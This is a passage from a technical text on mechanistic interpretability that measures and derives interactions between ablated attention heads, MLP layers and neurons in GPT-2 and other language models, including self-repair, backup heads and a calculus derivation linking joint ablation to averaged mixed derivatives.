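When c = 1, either a or b is enough to give the full output, so I(A,B) = +1. When c = 0, both are needed, so I(A,B) = −1. Erramilli's three groups also left a three-way remainder, so the interaction between two groups depended on whether the third was present.

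This matters for experiments that restore units. Restoring A and B in a network where only those two are ablated uses the same four runs as before. Restoring them in a complete run on the replacement prompt uses different runs, because C also has its replacement output. In the example, ablating from the original run gives an OR gate, and restoring from the replacement run may give an AND gate, even if both experiments are done correctly.

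### Averaging over prompts

Most published interactions are averages over prompts. Suppose two heads act as an OR gate on half the prompts and as an AND gate on the other half. Their interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero. The average score is 1 with both heads intact, 0.5 with either head ablated and 0 with both ablated, the same as for two heads that each contribute 0.5 independently.

The average of the signed values is still the right number for predicting what joint ablation does to the mean score. The average magnitude, which is 1 here, measures how much one head's effect typically depends on the other. But noise does not cancel in an average of magnitudes. If the true interaction is zero on every prompt but the random choice of replacement prompt adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average magnitude will be about 0.4.

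An average may not describe any actual case. Berrington de González and Cox cite a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease in men and no clear difference in women, and they consider the combined figure meaningless. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) uses the term "dispersion blindness" for choosing a network ablation by its mean effect when the effect varies widely between prompts. In GPT-2 small, training a predictor directly on the loss from each choice reduced that loss by 18.5% compared with predicting mean effects from the same information. Plotting the interaction for each prompt, or at least splitting the interactions by template, would reveal such variation.

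### Error across four runs

The interaction is calculated from four mean scores, so the sampling error in each mean contributes to its error. If logit differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each run uses its own set of 100 prompts, each mean has a standard error of 0.15. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of the interaction is 0.15 × √4 = 0.30. An estimated interaction of 0.5 is then less than two standard errors from zero.

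Using the same prompts in every run removes most of this error. Let a prompt have the intact score m, single effects α and β, and interaction ι. The four scores are m, m − α, m − β and m − α − β − ι. Combining them gives

I = (m − α) + (m − β) − (m − α − β − ι) − m = ι

When every run uses the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty and in the single effects cancel, leaving only the variation in the interaction itself. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.4, 100 shared prompts give a standard error of 0.04. With a separate set of prompts for each run, the same precision would take 5,625 prompts per run.

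The intervals that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report show the benefit. On 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 ± 0.14, ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44 ± 0.08, and ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68 ± 0.15. If the errors were independent, the interaction would have a margin of about 0.22, but the reported interaction is −2.52 ± 0.08.

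Erramilli's 128 name pairs in eight conditions make 1,024 prompts, but these are not independent, because prompts with the same frame or the same names resemble each other. The intervals therefore come from randomly resampling whole frames and name pairs rather than single prompts. Four frames still provide only weak evidence about other sentences.

Searching over many pairs adds another source of error. Among the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, about 515 would have a 95% interval that excludes zero even if no pair interacted, and the largest estimates will tend to be too large. Huang dealt with the same problem for single heads by choosing the five with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measuring them again on another 100. Their mean effect on the new prompts was 0.41 in log-probability, compared with 0.03 for random sets of five heads. Selected pairs also need to be measured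 again, with all four runs repeated on prompts not used to select them.

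## What interactions show in trained language models

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads and between MLP layers in GPT-2 small, on two tasks with 1,000 pairs of prompts each. Earlier researchers had worked out what many of these units do, so we can check whether the sign and size of an interaction match the known roles.

### Overlap between MLP layers

One of the tasks is Greater-Than. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. The score is the mean logit of the endings above 32 minus the mean logit of the endings up to 32. To ablate an MLP layer, the experimenters replaced its output with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01, for which almost every ending makes sense.

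Ablating MLP1 (the second layer's MLP, counting from zero) lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Once MLP2 is ablated, ablating MLP1 lowers the score by 0.590 instead of 0.374. Both MLPs matter in the intact network, so neither is a dormant backup, but their contributions partly overlap.

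| Pair | I, mean ablation | I, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Hanna and colleagues, who first mapped this circuit, described the early MLPs as a chain in which each layer depends on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. In a pure chain every interaction would be negative, because ablating an early layer removes part of the later layers' input. Four of the six pairs are negative. The positive interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 is not very surprising, because the chain has no link between them. The interaction between MLP2 and MLP3 is also positive, which does not fit the chain because MLP3 depends on MLP2.

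The likely explanation is that two units can overlap in what they do while one also supplies the other's input, and these two relationships change the interaction I in opposite directions. Suppose A outputs a = 1, B outputs b = 1 + a, and the score is Y = a + b − ab/2. The four scores are 2 (intact), 1 (A ablated), 1 (B ablated) and 0 (both ablated), so I = 0. Without the overlap term −ab/2, I would be −1. If B always output 2 when not ablated, I would be +1. The interaction can therefore be zero when a strong dependence and a strong overlap cancel.

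### Serial dependence among heads

The other task is the indirect object task, where the replacement outputs come from prompts with three unrelated names. In that circuit, the four S-inhibition heads receive information about the repeated name from nine earlier heads (the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads). All 36 pairwise interactions between the two groups are negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, with 95% intervals that exclude zero.

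The strongest interaction is between the induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6. Their single effects are 1.08 and 1.21, which add up to 2.30 before rounding, but ablating both heads has an effect of only 1.79. Once L5H5 is ablated, the effect of ablating L8H6 falls from 1.21 to 0.71. If L8H6 merely copied L5H5, it would fall to zero. The remaining effect is presumably due to signals that L8H6 still receives from other heads.

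The nine interactions between L8H6 and the earlier heads sum to −1.61, which is larger in magnitude than L8H6's whole effect, so the nine heads cannot each supply a separate share of its input. They partly depend on one another. For example, the previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads, so ablating either kind removes some of the same signal.

### Harm that depends on another head

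The same S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with both negative name movers.

| S-inhibition head | Its own effect | I with induction head L5H5 | I with negative name mover L10H7 | I with negative name mover L11H10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H3 | 0.51 | −0.067 | +0.173 | +0.112 |
| L7H9 | 0.99 | −0.240 | +0.366 | +0.249 |
| L8H6 | 1.21 | −0.503 | +0.630 | +0.420 |
| L8H10 | 0.96 | −0.203 | +0.447 | +0.220 |

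Ablating L8H6 roughly halves the harm done by two later heads. The effect of L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41. The heads' known roles suggest why. S-inhibition heads such as L8H6 turn the attention of later heads away from "John", so the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. With less S-inhibition, they attend to "Mary" less and do less damage. L8H6 also appears more important when L10H7 is ablated. Its effect rises from 1.21 to 1.84, because part of what L8H6 does in the intact network is direct L10H7, which lowers the logit of the right answer.

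This is also a serial dependence, even though the sign is positive. Suppose A outputs 1, two later units B and C both copy it, and the score is Y = 2b − c. Then I(A,B) = −2 and I(A,C) = +1. B and C depend on A in the same way, and the signs differ only because B raises the score and C lowers it.

L10H7's effect also depends on the name movers. It changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when all three are ablated, so the head starts to help. One possible reason is copy suppression, in which a head suppresses the model's own leading candidate for the next word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites earlier work by McDougall and colleagues on such a head in GPT-2 small. A head like that would mostly suppress "Mary" while the name movers are working. Without them, the leading name would more often be "John", which is useful to suppress.

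### Backup heads and a change of sign

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads backup name movers, so we would expect these heads to interact positively with the name movers. In the measurements below, all three name movers are ablated together.

| Backup head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated | I with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
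| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Attends equally to both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Attends equally to both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.028 |
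| L11H2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its logit | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.596 |

The effect of L10H2 grows about sixfold, as a backup's should. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely respond when the name movers are removed. This may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues selected the group. After knocking out the name movers, they took the heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold. A head with a small, steady effect could pass, because the threshold applied to the size of the effect after the knockout rather than its growth. The choice of output also matters. When Gong and colleagues measured effects on all the logits, the eight heads ranked near the top by growth.

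L11H2 is the head whose effect changes from harmful to helpful. This change is unlikely to be due to chance, because the sum of its intact effect and the interaction is 0.24, with a 95% margin of at most about 0.08 (the separate margins are 0.03 and 0.04). The head raises the logit of "John", which explains why it does harm in the intact network but not why it helps once the name movers are ablated.

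This interaction also appears only when the whole group is ablated. With only L9H9, the strongest name mover, ablated, the interaction with L11H2 is 0.008, with a margin of 0.011, so an experimenter who tested only that pair would have missed it. For L10H2, by contrast, ablating L9H9 alone gives an interaction of +0.146.

### One head against the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report a second quantity, which they call INT and compute for one head at a time. It compares two ways of measuring the same head. For L9H9, the steps are:

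1. Run the original prompt, but give L9H9 the output it has on the replacement prompt. The logit difference drops by 0.294. This is the ordinary ablation effect.
2. Run the replacement prompt, but give L9H9 the output it has on the original prompt. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" rises by 2.575.
3. Subtract the second number from the first: 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

Like I(A,B), this takes four runs. But the second unit B is replaced by everything that reaches the later layers without passing through L9H9, meaning the other heads in its layer and the whole residual stream coming into it. This "unit" is changed by changing the prompt, without any ablation. INT also has the opposite sign convention to I(A,B), so a negative value means the head matters less when the rest of the model has the original prompt.

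| Head | Role | Effect of ablating it in the original run | Effect of restoring it in the replacement run | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +0.29 | +2.58 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | +1.09 | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.11 | +0.48 | −0.37 |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +1.08 | +0.02 | +1.06 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | +1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
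| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

These differences change how the heads rank. L9H9 ranks first of 144 by restoring but twelfth by ablation. L9H6 drops from second to 142nd, so a researcher with only the ablation effects would have mistaken this name mover for one of the most harmful heads in the model. All nine heads that supply the S-inhibition heads rank in the top 26 by ablation, but only L5H5 does by restoring, in 19th place. When restored, their signal about a repeated name has nothing to act on, because the replacement prompt contains no repeated name.

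A large INT shows that a head's effect depends on its context, but not which part of the context is responsible. For example, redundancy with the eight backup heads does not appear to explain L9H9's value, because its interactions with them, measured one at a time, sum to only +0.32. The negative name movers are a better candidate, because they suppress what the name movers write, and Erramilli's largest group interaction was between those two groups.

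INT and pairwise interaction also differ for other heads. L10H10 has the most negative INT of the backups but almost no interaction with the name movers, whereas L11H2 has an INT of zero and the largest interaction in the group. L5H5 and L10H7 both have a positive INT, but their interactions with L8H6 have opposite signs. So one cannot use INT to choose which pairs to ablate together, at least not by looking for heads with similar values.

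Dependence on context also appears in models other than GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings by ablation and by restoring across several models. The correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.15 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL, but was 0.996 in GPT-2 small on a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. Small transformers compiled from known programs mostly lack this dependence. In 99 of 129, INT was below 0.00001 for every unit and pair of inputs, so a method that works well on them may not have been tested on interactions at all.

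### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Backup heads are one case of self-repair, in which later units offset an ablation by changing their outputs. Wang and colleagues came across it in a single circuit. McGrath and colleagues then looked for it throughout a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time and measured how each later layer's direct effect changed.

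When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that promoted the right answer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more to this recovery after early ablations, and MLPs contributed more after late ones. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network and so rewards robustness.

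Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used a million tokens of ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the lost direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

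Part of the repair needs no later head or neuron. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

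If the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change of scale repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. Among the MLP units, they traced much of the rest to small sets of neurons that normally erase the head's output and erase less of it after the ablation. These neurons differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clean explanation.

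Measuring self-repair means comparing the total effect of one ablation with its direct effect, whereas measuring the interaction I(A,B) requires a second ablation. The two have a simple relationship when B is in the last layer, the normalisation scale stays fixed and ablation sets outputs to zero. B's effect is then its contribution to the score, so I(A,B) is how much that contribution rises when A is ablated. A backup whose contribution goes from 0 to 0.6 has an interaction of +0.6 with A. A suppressor whose contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.4 has the same interaction, although it never supports the right answer.

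### Compensation in proportion to the lost signal

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the units that compensate for an ablated unit already respond to that unit in the intact network, and that the ablation only changes what they respond to. The word "backup" suggests a different account, in which a unit switches on when another fails. A single ablation can't distinguish these accounts, so Ahmad and colleagues varied how much of the signal they removed.

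Their task was to judge statements as true or false, and they tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Every statement had a partner with the opposite answer. They set the core's output to values between the one it has on the statement (λ = +1) and the one it has on the partner (λ = −1), with λ = 0 halfway. At each setting they measured the contribution of a later unit r, which fitted a straight line:

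E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Moving the core from +1 to λ changes the later unit's effect by γ_r(λ − 1). If γ_r is −0.5, the effect grows by 0.5 at λ = 0 and by 1.0 at full reversal (λ = −1). The effect of a unit that switched on only after a severe loss would instead stay flat and then rise. A line fitted to three settings of λ predicted the effects at two settings between them with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

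Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 units, which oppose the core in the intact network and oppose it less when its signal weakens. It was positive in the other 16, which pass the core's signal on. In the terms used here, a negative slope corresponds to a positive interaction, but only approximately, because the replacement value for the later unit also depends on λ. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

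If this is right, some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw may come from the ablations. Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove a different amount of signal on each prompt, so a fixed slope would produce a different amount of repair every time. But the evidence that self-repair has a single explanation is narrow. The main experiments use one task and read one answer token. The researchers chose most of the later units for having output vectors that point towards or away from words such as "true" and "false". The straight line holds only between the two natural values of the core.

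*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into three parts: a release of suppression, a backup response and the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and with twenty or more ablated it was at least twice as large as the release of suppression. The backup response may not come entirely from real backups, because it is the net change in all heads and MLP layers outside the ablated and copy-suppression heads. It may therefore include other units that were suppressing the answer and now suppress it less.

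### Pairs of neurons in a refusal circuit

Strong interactions between heads don't imply strong interactions between neurons. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the MLP neurons that make chat models refuse harmful requests. Their score was the mean logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus that of words such as "Sure". They scored each neuron separately and added up the scores, which is valid only if interactions between them are small.

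One study tested whether the effects of two single ablations add up to the joint effect by ablating all 105 pairs of the 15 top-ranked neurons in each of four models. In Qwen3-4B, the absolute interaction divided by the joint effect averaged 0.022 among pairs with measurable effects, so the sum of two single effects was typically within about 2% of the joint effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio averaged 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. The results for the other two models were unusable because their single effects were below the noise.

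The additive scores still underestimated the effect of ablating large sets. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the top 50 neurons changed a linear version of the score by 1.11 times the predicted amount, and ablating the top 1,000 changed it by 1.37 times. If pairwise interactions caused these shortfalls, prompts with a larger total interaction should have a larger shortfall. Liu and colleagues tested this with 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.18. They concluded that the interactions were noise that did not add up to a coherent correction.

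The test does not support a conclusion that strong. With 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a substantial one. The pairs also came only from the top 20 or 30 neurons, while the shortfall was greatest when 1,000 neurons were ablated.

Liu and colleagues also state that the effects of neurons in the same layer add exactly, because none of them receives another's output. But a later unit or the final normalisation can still combine their outputs. The low figure for same-layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B may be partly due to where those neurons are. Seven of the fifteen are in the last layer, where no later unit can combine their outputs.

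Their own results include an apparent exception. Before ablation, Qwen3.5-2B corrected 14 of 16 false statements by a user. Ablating one neuron made it accept one more false statement, ablating another made it accept two more, and ablating both made it accept five more. The interaction is +2 prompts, but additive losses in the logits can produce the same pattern in accuracy.

### Why heads and neurons might differ

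The two bodies of results become easier to compare when the head interactions are also divided by the joint effect.

| Pair | Absolute interaction ÷ joint effect |
|---|---|
| Heads L5H5 and L8H6, GPT-2 small | 0.28 |
| MLP1 and MLP2, GPT-2 small | 0.20 |
| Heads L2H2 and L8H6, GPT-2 small | 0.02 |
| Neurons in Qwen3-4B, average | 0.02 |
| Neurons in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, average | 0.06 |
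| Neurons in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, average | 0.26 |

The comparison is rough because the first three rows use effects averaged over prompts, while the others average ratios, which noise can inflate. Still, some pairs of heads are as close to additive as the neurons in Qwen3-4B, and neurons in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B interact almost as strongly as the most strongly interacting pair of heads in the table.

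Size probably explains some of the difference, since ablating one neuron should usually move the residual stream less than ablating a whole head. If the score is smooth and two ablations each move the residual stream a tenth as far, their single effects shrink to about a tenth and their interaction to about a hundredth, which makes the interaction about ten times smaller relative to the single effects. This follows from the relation between interactions and second derivatives. Small interactions can still matter in total, because 1,000 neurons form almost half a million pairs.

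The position of the ablated units also matters. The refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B are all in the last 7 of its 36 layers, so few later units can respond to their removal. L5H5 is in the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and the heads it influences redirect the attention of other heads. Liu and colleagues cite companion work that attributes the interactions across layers in Llama-3.1-8B to attention between the two neurons' layers.

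How the units were selected may matter at least as much. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activity changed on altered prompts, multiplied by how directly their output vector moved the score. This favours neurons that affect the answer directly and misses those that act through other neurons or are dormant. The heads in the indirect object circuit were found by tracing connections and ablating whole groups, which is a good way to find units that depend on each other. The core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied support this explanation. Each is a single neuron but carries a large share of the verdict, and changing the core neurons' output strongly altered the effects of later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of one later neuron went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the core's signal moved to its opposite and well beyond.

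### AND gates, OR gates and the sign of an interaction

A negative interaction can look like an AND gate, and a positive one like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda used the two gates to explain why ablating and restoring find different units. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* claims that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates.

The four scores for any pair can be matched arithmetically by a combination of gates. If I is positive, they match an ADDER gate plus an OR gate worth I. For MLP1 and MLP2, the ADDER inputs are worth 0.374 and 0.517 and the OR gate 0.216, which sum to the joint effect of 1.107. If I is negative, the scores match an ADDER gate plus an AND gate worth |I|. For L5H5 and L8H6, the ADDER inputs are worth 0.58 and 0.71 and the AND gate 0.50, which sum to 1.79.

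But this decomposition fits every possible set of four scores, so the fit is no evidence of a mechanism. The AND gate in the second example represents one head passing a signal to another, and the four runs can be explained without a unit that checks for both. L8H6 directs attention towards the right name and L10H7 lowers that name's logit, but the same arithmetic gives the pair an OR gate worth 0.63, as if either head could replace the other.

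According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs every input of an AND or ADDER gate but only one input of an OR gate. Someone who read the positive sign for L8H6 and L10H7 as an OR gate might therefore drop one of them as redundant. But dropping L8H6 lowers the measured output by 1.21 logits, while dropping L10H7 raises it by 1.25.

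The signs of the effects can rule out a plain AND or OR gate without extra runs. Removing an input from either gate can never raise the output, so a pair cannot be a plain gate if either unit has a negative effect, with or without the other unit present. L10H7 fails this check when paired with every S-inhibition head, and L11H2 fails it when paired with the name movers. MLP1–MLP2 and MLP2–MLP3 have positive interactions and are candidates for partial redundancy, though a positive interaction with no negative effects could also come from the final normalisation.

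All 36 pairs between S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them pass the check on average. A true AND gate would also pass, so identifying the pairs as a chain requires information from outside the four runs. Wang and colleagues had already traced which heads use which outputs, where each head attends and whose logit it raises.

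## Why joint ablation equals an averaged mixed derivative

The interaction I(A,B) compares four runs in which each unit is either intact or fully ablated, while a derivative describes an arbitrarily small change. Partial ablation connects the two. Give unit A a gate s, a number from 0 to 1. (These gates are dials on single units and have nothing to do with AND and OR gates.) If A would output a in the current run and its replacement value is a′, its gated output is

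(1 − s)a + sa′

At s = 0.25, for example, the output has moved a quarter of the way to its replacement. Unit B has a gate t that works in the same way. Y(s,t) is the score after every later unit has run again, and the usual four runs are the corners of a square:

| | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **s = 0** | Y(0,0), intact | Y(0,1), B ablated |
| **s = 1** | Y(1,0), A ablated | Y(1,1), both ablated |

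In this notation, I(A,B) = Y(1,0) + Y(0,1) − Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

### Adding up the slopes

Write Yₛ and Yₜ for the derivatives of Y with respect to the two gates, and Yₛₜ for the mixed second derivative. According to the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in a function is the integral of its slope along the way. With B's gate fixed at t, ablating A therefore lowers the score by

Y(0,t) − Y(1,t) = −∫₀¹ Yₛ(s,t) ds

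At t = 0 this is E(A), and at t = 1 it is E(A given B). The interaction is the second minus the first:

I(A,B) = −∫₀¹ [Yₛ(s,1) − Yₛ(s,0)] ds

The bracket contains another total change, this time in A's slope as B's gate moves from 0 to 1. Applying the theorem again gives

I(A,B) = −∫₀¹∫₀¹ Yₛₜ(s,t) dt ds

The square has an area of 1, so the double integral is the average of the mixed derivative over the square, and the interaction is exactly minus that average. For the two invented heads with scores of 3.6, 2.4, 3.1 and 1.4, the average mixed derivative is −0.5, however the score varies between the corners.

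The average mixed derivative depends only on the corners, so it doesn't matter that the partly ablated networks are artificial. Moving each output to its replacement along a smooth curve instead of a straight line would change the mixed derivative at individual points but not its average.

The result holds in the toy networks. Both units output 1 and ablation sets them to 0, so a = 1 − s and b = 1 − t.

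| Network | Y(s,t) | Mixed derivative | I from the four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = a + b | 2 − s − t | 0 | 0 |
| Y = ab | (1 − s)(1 − t) | 1 | −1 |
| Y = a + b − ab | 1 − st | −1 | +1 |
| Y = a²b² | (1 − s)²(1 − t)² | 4(1 − s)(1 − t) | −1 |

In the first three networks, the mixed derivative is constant, so its value anywhere gives the interaction. In the last network, it is 4 when both units are intact, falls to 0 when either is fully ablated, and averages 1 over the square. The four runs give the same outputs as for Y = ab, so we cannot tell from them where in the square the curvature lies. Curvature in one unit alone can change the single-ablation effects but not the interaction.

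### When the result holds

The derivation requires Y to be twice continuously differentiable in the two gates, which the usual operations of a transformer allow. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that even the divisions preserve this smoothness, because softmax divides by a sum that is always positive and layer normalisation adds a small positive constant before taking the square root and dividing. Networks with ReLU activations have kinks and need separate treatment. The score must also be smooth. Logit differences and probabilities are smooth, but accuracy jumps when the top answer changes, so the result doesn't apply to the digit classifier's accuracy figures.

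The chain rule accounts for the effect of changing the scale of the score. If f(Y) is the rescaled score, its mixed derivative is

f′(Y) Yₛₜ + f″(Y) Yₛ Yₜ

In the earlier example with logit differences of 4, 2, 2 and 0, and straight lines between them, Yₛₜ is 0 and both slopes are −2. The mixed derivative is therefore 4f″(Y), and the interaction has the opposite sign to f″. For probability, f″ changes sign where the right answer has half the probability, which is why the starting point mattered.

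### Two units that write to the same point

Heads in one layer add their outputs to the residual stream at the same point, and neither head's output depends on the other's. Let z be the stream at this point in the intact run, and Ψ the function that turns the stream into the score. Let Δa = a′ − a and Δb = b′ − b be the steps that the two ablations take, which are now vectors. Then

Y(s,t) = Ψ(z + sΔa + tΔb)

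The slope in s is the dot product of Δa with the gradient of Ψ. Differentiating that in t gives

Yₛₜ = Δaᵀ H Δb

where H is the Hessian of Ψ. Written out, the right-hand side multiplies each entry of Δa by each entry of Δb and by the matching entry of H, and adds up the products. Neither step depends on s or t, so both can come out of the integral:

I(A,B) = −Δaᵀ H̄ Δb

H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four values of the stream.

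This Hessian has a row for each coordinate of the stream, not for each unit, so its diagonal entries can contribute. Suppose both units write to the same single coordinate, with outputs a and b, and the score is (a + b)². The Hessian is then the number 2. If both outputs are 1 and ablation sets them to 0, both steps are −1 and the formula gives −2. The scores from the four runs, 4, 1, 1 and 0, give the same value.

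The formula also limits how large an interaction can be:

|I(A,B)| ≤ |Δa| × |Δb| × (largest curvature on the parallelogram)

Here |Δa| and |Δb| are the lengths of the steps, and curvature means the largest absolute second derivative of Ψ along any unit direction. The limit holds because the interaction is an average over the parallelogram, and no point there contributes more than this product. Reducing both steps to a tenth of their length reduces the limit to at most a hundredth of its value, which is the reason given earlier for expecting neurons to interact less than heads.

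The network with Y = (a + b)² reaches the limit exactly, but others stay far below it. For example, suppose Ψ = z₁² + z₂², and A writes only to z₁ and B only to z₂. Unit steps then give a limit of 2 but an interaction of 0. Small steps therefore guarantee a small interaction as long as the curvature is moderate, but the interaction can still be small when large steps pass through a strongly curved region.

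### Two published versions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this formula and limit in their Proposition 3.2 for INT, the interaction between one unit and its bypass (everything that reaches the same point of the stream without passing through the unit). In INT, both steps come from switching between the two prompts, and the opposite sign convention removes the minus sign. The proof for two ablated units that write to the same point is otherwise the same.

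They use the limit to explain why ablating and restoring rank heads almost identically when the two prompts are nearly the same, since both steps are then short. They think it also explains why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun, found that the two effects of each head were about equal. On another of their tasks, taken from the same work by Vig and colleagues on gender bias, the rankings correlate at only 0.60. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because step length is only part of the limit and rankings can also diverge when many heads have effects close to zero. But it does mean that similar prompts don't guarantee similar rankings, so the agreement still has to be measured.

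Lin, Hussien and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR-Pruner*, derive the formula for two units in one layer. Their subject is pruning, mostly of image classifiers, and their score is the loss averaged over the data. Higher loss is worse, so their second difference of the loss has the same sign as I. If pruning a neuron sets its activity to zero, its step is minus its activity h, along that neuron's own coordinate. On a single input the interaction of neurons i and j in the loss is then

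hᵢ × hⱼ × (averaged second derivative of the loss in i and j)

A neuron that is silent on an input cannot interact with any other neuron in its layer on that input. Lin and colleagues caution that activity alone doesn't measure pruning risk, because the risk also depends on the curvature and the effects of single ablations.

### Moving one head gradually

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested how the interaction grows with step length. For six heads of GPT-2 small with different roles in the indirect object task, they moved the patched output gradually from its original value to its replacement and computed INT along the way. The magnitude of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, with negative values for the name mover L9H9 and positive values for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

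If the averaged Hessian were constant, the formula would predict this straight line, so the result suggests that the curvature linking each head to the rest of the stream changes little along the head's own path. But only the head's step varied in length, while the bypass step always covered the full distance from one prompt to the other. Had both steps grown together, constant curvature would have made INT grow with the square of the distance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the curvature in the intact network alone would predict the full interaction. The curves are also averaged over prompts, so bends on individual prompts may cancel out.

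### Units in different layers

The vector formula fails when B is in a later layer and depends on A. Take the simplest chain, in which A outputs a, B outputs b = wa and the score is Y = vb, with constants w and v. Treated as a function of two independent numbers a and b, the score is a straight line in b, and all its second derivatives are zero. But zero-ablating A, B or both takes the score from vwa to 0, so

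I(A,B) = 0 + 0 − 0 − vwa = −vwa

The missing piece is that ablating A changes what ablating B removes, in this case from wa to nothing.

The gates capture this because B's gate acts on whatever B outputs in the current run. With A's gate at s, B outputs wa(1 − s), and B's gate at t reduces this to wa(1 − s)(1 − t). The score is vwa(1 − s)(1 − t), its mixed derivative is vwa, and the interaction is −vwa, as measured. Every part of this network is linear, and the product arises only because the two gates act one after the other on the same signal.

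For any pair with B in the later layer, let b(s) be what B would output with A's gate at s, and let g be the gradient of the score with respect to B's gated output. Moving B's gate changes the score at the rate g · (b′ − b(s)). Differentiating this in s gives

Yₛₜ = (∂g/∂s) · (b′ − b(s)) − g · (db/ds)

The term with ∂g/∂s comes from curvature, meaning that A's gate changes how sensitive the score is to B. The term with db/ds comes from dependence, meaning that A's gate changes B's output. For two heads in the same layer, db/ds is zero, so only the curvature term remains. In the linear chain, g is always v, so only the dependence term remains. Many pairs in real circuits will have both, and the four runs measure only their total.

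### Replacing an output or subtracting from it

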